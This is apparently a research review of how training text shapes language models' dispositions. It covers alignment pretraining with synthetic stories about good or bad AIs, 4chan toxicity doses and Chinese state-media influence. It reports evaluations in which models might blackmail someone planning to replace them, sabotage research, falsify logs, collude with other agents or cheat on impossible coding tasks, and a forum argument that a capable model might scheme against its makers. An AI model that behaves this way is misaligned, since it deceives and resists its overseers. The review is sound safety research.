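| Synthetic text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with a prompt asking for harmlessness |
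|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned, at the end | 73% | 46% | 43% |

*Misaligned choices on the matched questions.*

When added at the end of training, good text moved the base model by 44 points and bad text by 29, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 6. Late misaligned text also generalised, raising the held-out rate from 40% to 60% or 68%. Bad examples still had less effect than their number would predict, but they matter more than the headline figures suggest.

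The remaining gap is plausibly there because the misaligned options look wrong. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless. Ordinary text mostly favours honesty over scheming, and the multiple-choice questions in midtraining reward picking the right answer. All of this adds to the effect of the aligned documents and reduces the effect of the misaligned ones.

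### A second dose hidden in the timing experiment

The models that received synthetic text throughout got 5 billion tokens of it in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The midtraining-only models got the same 500 million but no synthetic text in pretraining. Comparing them gives something close to a response curve with two non-zero doses, apart from other differences between the pretraining runs.

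Adding more aligned text made little difference. The base model chose misaligned options 6% of the time after 500 million tokens and 9% after 5.5 billion, so the effect had apparently already saturated at the smaller amount. That amount is about 190,000 tokens per scenario, less than half the 420,000 tokens used in the backdoor experiments. Even fewer may be enough, because most models reached their final rates early in midtraining. Tice and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 8.4 billion tokens, and a model trained on 1% synthetic data would have seen only about 84 million synthetic tokens by the first one.

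Unexpectedly, the model trained on eleven times as much misaligned text was less misaligned, at 51% against 67%. Its misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no configuration error and have no explanation. The multiple-choice questions first appeared at that point and may have taught the model to look for the right answer, but the midtraining-only model saw the same questions and its rate rose.

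The type of text mattered more than its amount. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the scenario documents. Most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and there were only 5,219 rewritten classics, averaging about 169,000 tokens each. The scenario documents also resembled the test much more closely.

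### What survives post-training

All the models were then trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After this post-training, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned text throughout shrank from 36 points to 22. With a system-prompt instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was 24 points.

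Post-training also changed which timing worked best. Text at the very end had the largest effect on the base model, but after post-training the model with aligned text throughout did best by a small margin. The midtraining-only model was well behind at 24%. The extra 5 billion tokens, which added nothing to the base model's score, may therefore have made the disposition harder to displace. This is uncertain because there was only one run of each, and because the model trained on aligned text at the end reached 15% with the small dose.

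Aligned models got somewhat worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests rather than about deception or power-seeking. This also makes their post-training a weak baseline for measuring how much alignment pretraining helps. OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size with its developers' own pretraining and post-training, chose misaligned options 15% of the time without alignment pretraining. That is about as good as the best models in the experiment, so the benefit to a developer with a stronger recipe could be much smaller than 22 points.

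The most surprising result in the table is that the model with misaligned text throughout scored 27%, below the unfiltered model's 35%. Its developers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text. Models given the misaligned text late showed no such benefit and stayed around 45%. The 8-point difference is between two single runs, though, and may partly reflect how the models were trained. The unfiltered model started from an existing checkpoint, while the model with misaligned text throughout had its own pretraining run with the data in a different order.

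After another 728 million tokens of harmless training on multiple-choice and Python exercises, the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. OpenAI's follow-up, which used heavier reasoning training, found that such differences persisted much less.

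General ability fell modestly but unevenly. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% with aligned text throughout training, and to 47% when that text was added late. Some individual scores fell by 11 points, including one for everyday physical reasoning. The model with misaligned text throughout averaged 46%, so good behaviour does not seem to cause the decline. The web corpus had been tuned for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores.

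### How much the experiment can bear

Tice and colleagues built the training text from some of the test questions, so a model could do well on those by memorising answers. Memorisation can't explain the result on the held-out questions, where aligned text lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. But the cause could still be shallower than a change in values, because a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. A model could score well on both by learning that the likely answer is the one in which the AI defers to its developers.

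Tice and colleagues offer two further checks on the test. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the options are labelled correctly. Their own models also scored much worse after the bad-advice fine-tuning, so the test responds to misalignment from another source. Both results suggest that the questions measure something related to misalignment. They can't show that a model that picks the right letter would also act well when given tools and a long task, and Tice and colleagues say that they measured propensities and not execution. They chose to train several weak models rather than one strong enough for agentic tests.

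They defend their use of a single seed by citing other researchers who found training to be surprisingly stable across seeds. They also cite their averaging over prompt formats, but that only addresses differences in wording. Their own results are a better defence. The six base models they trained with aligned text, on filtered and unfiltered corpora and at three points in training, all scored 9% or lower. A seed effect could not plausibly lower the score that far six times from a starting point of 31% or 45%. The 6-point rise from misaligned text and the capability losses have no such support.

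These results don't show the full relationship between the amount of text and its effect. The filtering experiment compared only two amounts, all of the flagged text and almost none of it. A developer whose filter catches half of the hostile stories can't tell from this experiment whether to expect half the benefit.

### Later experiments with more doses

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in models of 4 to 110 billion parameters. They started from existing base models instead of repeating the pretraining experiment. They used an invented world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a fair-allocation charter, and control models trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

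Every model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest bid led to the same choice. The examples did not indicate why that choice was right. The test used cases where the two conflicted, and the score was how often the model followed the charter.

| Tokens about the charter | 4B model | 12B model | 27B model | 110B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
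| 1 million | 11% (12%) | 18% (21%) | | |
| 5 million | 11% (10%) | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | |
| 19–20 million | | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | 84% (53%) |
| 50 million | 12% (9%) | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | |
| 190 million | | | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | | | | 89% (none) |

*Control models in brackets. The 110B model's 20-million-token run used an earlier training recipe.*

The 12-billion-parameter model gives the best response curve so far for text about how AIs behave. The curve rises smoothly, and each extra token has less effect than the last. The counting learner fits it surprisingly well. If the competing influences are equivalent to 36 million tokens and favour the charter 22% of the time, which is about the average of the controls, the formula predicts 24%, 32%, 49% and 67% for the four doses. The measured values are 18%, 39%, 49% and 65%. This is a weak test, because it fits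 one adjustable number to only four points. The formula also fails for the largest model, which levels off near 90% instead of the predicted 98% or so.

The controls differ only in how much unrelated text they were trained on, yet the 27-billion-parameter controls range from 26% to 43%. Each model made 3,000 test decisions, so little of this noise comes from the test itself. Differences of less than about 15 points between single runs are therefore weak evidence of an effect, and in the 27-billion-parameter model the differences at all doses up to 19 million tokens are that small.

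Model size affected the result more than the number of tokens did. Charter-following did not increase in the smallest model after 50 million tokens, but it reached 84% in the largest after 20 million. Baines and colleagues also confirmed that the kind of text matters. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens raised charter-following to 65% when about half the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules, but to only 37% when all of them described the rules without examples. That fits the pretraining experiment, in which fiction did poorly.

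More charter text did not make the disposition more resistant to conflicting fine-tuning data. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 task examples with ones that favoured the cheapest bid, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the largest model trained on 190 million tokens of charter text. With a billion tokens, it fell to 17%. A response curve can look saturated when the fine-tuning data is compatible with the disposition, but that is very weak evidence of what happens when later data conflicts with it.

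In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), from the same research group as the original experiment, used one dose of 300 million tokens. Their documents showed AIs misbehaving, but only in a special mode marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice under a prompt with that word, and tested it without the word. Misalignment on six broad tests, including an open-ended version of the multiple-choice scenarios, was about 20 points lower than in a model with neither the documents nor the prompt. The same prompt without the documents did not help. So text about bad AIs can reduce misbehaviour if it ties the misbehaviour to a context, and anyone predicting the effect by counting "negative" documents would get its direction wrong. The result did not replicate reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion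 parameters.

### Could it backfire?

A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that the method may work on today's models but fail on more capable ones. Language models are good at telling where a text comes from. Synthetic stories about good AIs are not reviewed, discussed or turned into fan fiction elsewhere in the corpus, so a capable model might recognise them as fabricated and conclude that its makers tried to control what it believes. It might then adopt a character familiar from fiction, the child who discovers that the parents lied and rebels. Such a model would be prone to scheming, and the attitude could be hard to remove because it began in pretraining.

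A defender of the method replied that there is no evidence for this, and that a model with a good starting character seems less likely to resent its training than a neutral one. Developers can also simply tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. On the evidence, the two sides cited different experiments. One found that models learn to discount low-quality sources, and another that the stated reliability of a source made little difference to whether synthetic documents implanted a belief. The post's author answered that the second experiment also found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world, and that it used only 20 million tokens, against 11 billion in alignment pretraining. (Each model actually saw half of that, since the 11 billion includes both the aligned and the misaligned documents.)

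Another commenter made what seems to be the best objection. To resent the documents, a model would have to be aware of its situation while reading them, or recall them in detail later. It would also need a reason to single them out from the other synthetic text in its training. Such a reason is hard to find in a corpus with as much machine-written text as K2-Horizon's. The post's author thinks there is one, because stories about AIs make claims about the world, unlike math exercises.

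The author concedes that the evidence is weak and that the worry depends on a long chain of steps. But it still matters when choosing how much text to use. If recognition is the danger, a larger number of similar documents gives a model more to recognise, while the base-model results suggest that most of them add no benefit. A developer could use a tenth of the text, label it honestly, and lose little on the measurements made so far, except perhaps some of the effect's persistence through post-training.

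## How later training changes the effect

Developers rarely release a base model as an assistant, so the practical importance of a pretraining effect depends on how much of it remains after post-training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of the benefit of aligned text remained. But commercial reasoning models go through much heavier post-training than theirs did.

### A test with heavy reasoning training

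OpenAI came closest to testing this under commercial conditions. It used three copies of a model about the size of its small reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad AIs, and the third on neither. Reasoning training followed, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers.

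OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three copies ended up about equally good at science questions and programming contests, so differences in ability can't explain differences in behaviour.

The effect was weaker on tests that were less similar to the documents. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three chose the aligned option much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the held-out textbook questions.

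The copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The copy with good examples did better on a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail a person who planned to replace it, and the copy with bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. Oddly, both did at least as well as the third copy on all seven tests.

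The agentic tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. The copy with good examples did best on two of them, which involved colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one about verifying long documents. The copy with bad examples did better than it on many of the tests, and the differences largely cancelled out in the average.

OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needs fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This could also explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained with misaligned text throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the one trained on unfiltered data. But OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, not good behaviour, so the explanation works only if good behaviour improves as a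 side effect. That may be true, since scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during that stage.

Two other explanations are possible. Training on documents full of AI safety scenarios may make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, as OpenAI points out. Or the extra training may have helped regardless of its subject. The experiment can't rule this out, because the third copy didn't train on 340 million tokens of unrelated documents.

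### Why the effect may not have generalised

The amount of data, 340 million tokens, is probably not the full explanation, because much smaller amounts have changed behaviour in agentic tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. After some generic chat training, this model was significantly less likely to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime than a model that had not been trained on the stories. A larger mix of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Bigger collections generally worked better, but they also differed in content, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

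The type of document is a more likely explanation. Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI picking one of two options in a dilemma. Anthropic's stories describe a whole character and the reasons for its choices, and they are not about blackmail. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also suggests that how the documents are written matters a great deal. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits and spent weeks without a positive result. Their early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably act on them. Results improved on most of their behavioural tests after they planned each document around a trait, how it shows and why. They changed several things at once, so they can't say which one helped.

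The OpenAI and Anthropic results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was one of the tests on which both of OpenAI's document-trained copies, even the one trained on stories of misbehaviour, clearly beat the third copy. Kutasov and colleagues had no comparison model trained on examples of misbehaviour, so some of the improvement they found could come from reading about AI ethics in any form.

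The text may also have come too late, since Tice and colleagues' aligned text lasted better when it ran throughout training. Or the reasoning training may simply have overwhelmed it. To separate these explanations, a developer could start with OpenAI's setup and change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | Use 34 million, 340 million and 3.4 billion tokens | The gap on chat tests grows with the amount |
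| Wrong kind of document | Replace the scenarios with the same amount of text explaining the model's principles | Only the explanations produce a gap on chat tests |
| Text came too late | Spread the same text through pretraining | The gap survives reasoning training only when the text comes early |
| Later training too strong | Run the chat tests before, during and after reasoning training | A gap is there at the start and then closes |

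The last of these takes the least compute, because it needs no new pretraining. If the gap on chat tests is already missing before reasoning training begins, later training can't have erased it. The base model would first need a little chat training so that it could respond to the tests.

### What the later training contains

A few explicit examples in post-training can change a model's behaviour as much as a large number of documents. In the invented shipping world of Baines and colleagues, training a 27-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the fair-allocation charter raised charter-following from 43% to 75%. Without any charter documents, replacing 164 of the 8,192 task examples with ones that favoured the charter raised it to 85%. Using both raised it to 91%.

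The training method matters too. In a 26-billion-parameter model that learned the task from demonstrations, charter documents raised charter-following from 20% to 40%. When the model learned by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning, the documents made a difference of only 8 points. A version that did write out its reasoning still had the information from the charter documents but no longer acted on it. It sometimes quoted phrases from them and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

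A developer who only asks a model about its values can miss this loss and conclude that midtraining worked. After fine-tuning with 164 examples that favoured the cheapest bid, the largest model mostly stopped following the charter, yet it explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Later training can weaken a value even when it is unrelated to that value, just as fine-tuning can weaken a planted brand preference. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents, or 5.12 million tokens, that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The question-and-answer model was trained on only 0.19 million tokens, so the comparison favours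 the documents. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, then tested which kind of later training weakens the effect. They fine-tuned a similar compassion-trained model on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. Its score on the English questions fell from 60% to 36% after helpfulness training but was 65% after coding, which was not a significant change. They attribute the difference to helpfulness training competing for the same internal features as compassion, while coding mostly uses others.

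The results fit that explanation, but the helpfulness-trained model may instead just have written poorer answers, since it also lost 33 points on the test's control questions and 12 points on a separate test of general moral reasoning. Seawell and colleagues did not apply the same fine-tuning to a model without the compassion documents, which would have shown how much of the drop was specific to the planted value. Training on coding also lowered the score when it was done with reinforcement learning. That model scored 30% on the full multilingual test, compared with about 44% for the starting model, averaging its English and non-English scores.

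Stages of post-training may also differ in how much they change a model's dispositions. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that small Llama and Qwen models took on contested topics. Supervised fine-tuning largely set those stances, even when the data was meant only to teach instruction-following, and preference optimisation afterwards changed them very little. If this holds more widely, a developer could learn most of what will happen to a pretrained value by testing the model right after supervised fine-tuning, unless heavy reinforcement learning like OpenAI's follows.

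Anthropic's results on reinforcement learning are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on harmlessness tasks, and the advantage from the constitution documents lasted to the end of training. However, that training rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, so the result doesn't show that the advantage would persist through training that rewards something else, such as making money or passing a coding test by any means.

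### Alignment elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a theory of why post-training might fail to replace what a model learned in pretraining. They claim that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour after even a small amount of further training, an effect they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a dataset well can encode it in fewer bits, so bits per token measure how well the model fits each dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then trains on a third, much smaller one. Under certain assumptions about how the data is distributed, Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to the first two worsens in inverse proportion to their sizes:

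size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets

If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, further training reduces the model's fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

By this logic, later training should also easily undo the effect of a few million tokens of midtraining, which fits the quick loss of animal compassion. The effects of larger amounts of data should last longer in proportion to their size, but the evidence is mixed. Baines and colleagues gave their largest model about five times as much charter text, and it became hardly any more resistant to conflicting examples. However, the theory is about how well a model compresses data, and a small loss of fit could still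 change which of two options the model chooses.

Ji and colleagues looked for two signs of elasticity. One, which they call resistance, is that a model should be easier to move back towards its starting point than to move forward. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained each checkpoint on the others' answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, but the difference was sometimes less than 1%. A later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier one's state, so some of this difference may have nothing to do with pretraining.

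The other sign is rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model should fall back faster when later trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training started higher, dropped faster and then levelled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, tested after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

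If this pattern continues, pretraining data will matter more as models grow, because post-training will be easier to undo. But the rebound experiment is weak evidence that models are pulled back towards their pretraining. The second round of training explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so the models would have moved that way even without such a pull, and the ones that started higher had further to fall. A better test would be to train on neutral text and measure whether the model moved closer to its base version. The ranges are also narrow, with only a 50% increase in pretraining data, and Ji and colleagues say they have not measured how elasticity grows with size or followed it through a full training process.

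### When to introduce the text

If early training is hard to undo, safety text should perhaps be included from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens of pretraining. The safety text was harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. In some runs, the researchers also inserted a special marker into harmful text. They introduced all this at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model was trained on only safe text throughout. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

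With ordinary sampling, the base models that started on safety text after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. The models with those middle start times were also the safest after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and the model that started at about 20% was then the safest. A model may need some general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about harm, but Sam and colleagues did not test this explanation.

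The best time to start also depends on how the developer generates text with the model. Sam and colleagues tried a second method, which discards a continuation if the model predicts that the harm marker will come next. With this method, starting at the beginning worked best, both before and after the mathematics training. The model had more time to link the marker to harmful content, and its internal activations separated safe from harmful text more cleanly.

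Models that started on the mixture containing safety text earlier also trained on more of it. A model that started at the beginning of pretraining trained on 600 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 480 billion for one that started 20% of the way through and 240 billion for one that started at 60%. The model trained on the most safety text was not the safest under ordinary sampling, so more was not always better. But the error bands reflect repeated sampling of each model's answers, not variation between pretraining runs, so the exact ranking of start times could change in a repeat. Isolating the effect of timing would require training each model on the same number of safety tokens, with a higher share in the runs that start late.

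## Adding toxic and political text in measured amounts

Synthetic documents are more uniform than most web text, and they often resemble the test used to measure their effect. Both problems are smaller in experiments with natural text. Two research teams have also tested natural text in enough different amounts to plot how a model's response changes with the dose, one using abusive forum posts and the other using Chinese state news.

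### Six doses of 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch. Every model got the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a web corpus that its makers had filtered to remove toxic and low-quality pages. The researchers added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, at 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, and trained two models with different seeds at each dose. The highest dose was between 5 and 6 billion tokens.

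The amount of clean text stayed fixed, so no model could get worse merely from having less of it. But the amount and the share of toxic text rose together, so the design can't show which of them matters. The researchers could test so many amounts because the models had only about a billion parameters. All twelve runs together took at most 2,300 H100 hours, about a ninth of what Tice and colleagues used for one run.

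To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen, which contains benign and hateful statements about demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse. An automatic classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The base models became more toxic as the share of toxic text in the pretraining data rose to 20%. Between 0% and 10%, the score rose from 41 to 50 on ToxiGen and from 31 to 46 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

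The results so far are what a counting learner would produce. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with activation steering, which works much like adding a persona vector, and the results were surprising. At every steering strength, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares. Even above 10%, the steered models were less toxic than the steered model trained with no 4chan text.

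| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

*Toxicity on ToxiGen, and loss on ordinary web text.*

Weak steering gave the most impressive result. It made the 10% model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with much less damage to ordinary text. The 2.6 in the bottom row is less useful, because steering that hard raised the 10% model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. The advantage was smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts, where weak steering brought the two models to 20 and 25.

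Developers seldom rely on steering, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more:

| 4chan share | ToxiGen, fine-tuned | ToxiGen, preference-optimised | Real Toxicity Prompts, fine-tuned | Real Toxicity Prompts, preference-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
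| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

The preference-optimised curves dip clearly and are flat between 10% and 15%. The curves for supervised fine-tuning have the same shape, but they vary by only about two points, which is too little to trust with two seeds. Preference optimisation lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by only 2.5 points, but it lowered the 10% model's score by 22. A developer who tested only base models would therefore filter out all of the 4chan text, while one who tested after preference optimisation would keep some.

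The best amount for a large model could be very different. A 10% share of the 22 trillion tokens used to train the mid-sized K2-Horizon models would be 2.2 trillion tokens, probably far more abusive forum text than any developer could collect. If the number of tokens matters rather than the share, the experiment's roughly 2 billion tokens would be only 0.01% of that training data, and an unfiltered web crawl may already contain that much. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

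### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. It has to store several features in overlapping directions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with directions for harmless things, pushing against toxicity also damages those. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

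entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line).

The researchers used a toy transformer to test how a feature's entanglement depends on how often it appears in the training data. The data came from three random processes with four symbols each, for a total of twelve features. The model had only four dimensions to store them in, so even the best possible arrangement would leave an average entanglement of about 0.43. The trained models typically reached about 0.8. The researchers then made one process rarer than the other two and trained ten models with different random seeds at each level of rarity. The rare process's features were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell towards the average as the process's share of the data grew.

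The corresponding test in the language models used probes, which are simple classifiers that distinguish toxic from harmless text using a small part of the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it. But the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 heads whose probes are most accurate.

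This evidence supports the falling part of the curve better than the later rise. The probe comparison used the 25% model, which represents toxicity better than the clean model but was harder to steer than the 10% model. The most likely reason is that adding 4chan text gives post-training more toxicity to remove but also makes the removal more effective, and the second effect levels off first.

All the toxic text came from 4chan, which has its own slang and format. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to recognise 4chan, and post-training just steered them away from writing like it. Using toxic text from many sources would test this, as would training a control model on the same amount of polite forum text.

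Better control over toxicity may not improve other kinds of safety. Li and colleagues attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. That 7.5-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 10 points with 200 prompts.

Still, the 4chan curves make it more believable that early misaligned text helped Tice and colleagues' model behave better after post-training. They also suggest that the benefit would disappear at a high enough dose.

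### State media in Chinese training data

Political text raises a different problem, because governments can produce it in bulk and distribute it for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents six linked studies on whether such text already affects language models. Most of the studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print.

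The first study measured how much Chinese government messaging web-crawled training data already contains. The researchers used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web crawls, and counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article. Human readers judged that in at least 86% of sampled pairs just above the cut-off, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

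About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, so filtering by source would miss it.

Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. These percentages are more useful than the overall 1.64% for predicting what a model will say about a leader, because the overall figure includes pages on unrelated subjects, such as football. They are still rough estimates of the dose. Most matching documents copied only a passage, so the share of tokens is smaller than the share of documents. But the two collections cover only a fraction of what the state controls, so the percentages also leave out some state text.

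The makers of commercial models do not publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised state media text. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each, and counted how often the models completed it almost exactly. The rates ran from 3% to nearly 10%, at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. State phrases were also harder to guess, because their opening words had more possible continuations in the corpus. The models had therefore very probably trained on the text, though memorisation doesn't show how much of it their training data contained.

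### Ten doses of scripted news

For the dose experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three collections:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
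- general Chinese web text of similar length, without anything that resembled state-coordinated media

Each copy received 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most 33 million tokens in total. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 6,400 examples, then fine-tuned every checkpoint and the original model on the same 6,700 or so instructions, mostly in English. They asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether the checkpoint or the original had given the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50% would mean no change.

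All three curves rose above 50%. The scripted articles had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 examples, a tenth of the text, the copy trained on them gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The score can't go above 100%, so this was already about 60% of the possible rise from 50%, and the remaining text could add little more than 20 points. Most of the bend in the curve must therefore lie below the smallest dose tested, and finding a threshold or a starting slope would require checkpoints after 100 or 1,000 examples.

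Unscripted state news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news did. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After the full dose, the copy trained on web text also answered yes, the copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

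The web-text curve shows that part of the shift comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The best estimate of scripting's effect is therefore the gap between scripted and unscripted news, not the whole rise from 50% to 80%. Even that gap may partly reflect subject matter, because the matching used topics as broad as "local politics", and scripted articles within a topic may contain more about the party and its leaders.

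Consistency is another plausible reason for the gap. Scripted articles repeat the same official phrases, and Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they word their key ideas consistently. Similarly, in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, errors that followed one rule had more effect than random ones.

The score measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers all became very slightly more favourable would score 100%. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news still had the largest effect, so the ranking of the collections doesn't depend on the scoring method.

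The main result also held in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and when the researchers let training change fewer directions in the parameters. Answers about other countries changed much less. The shift carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. However, translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the shift, so even a small amount of later training can change its size.

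### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

If state media shapes a model mainly through the language it is written in, a commercial model should give answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. The researchers translated each pair of answers into the same language, so the nine research assistants comparing them didn't know which language each was originally in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China, and 53% of the time for other questions.

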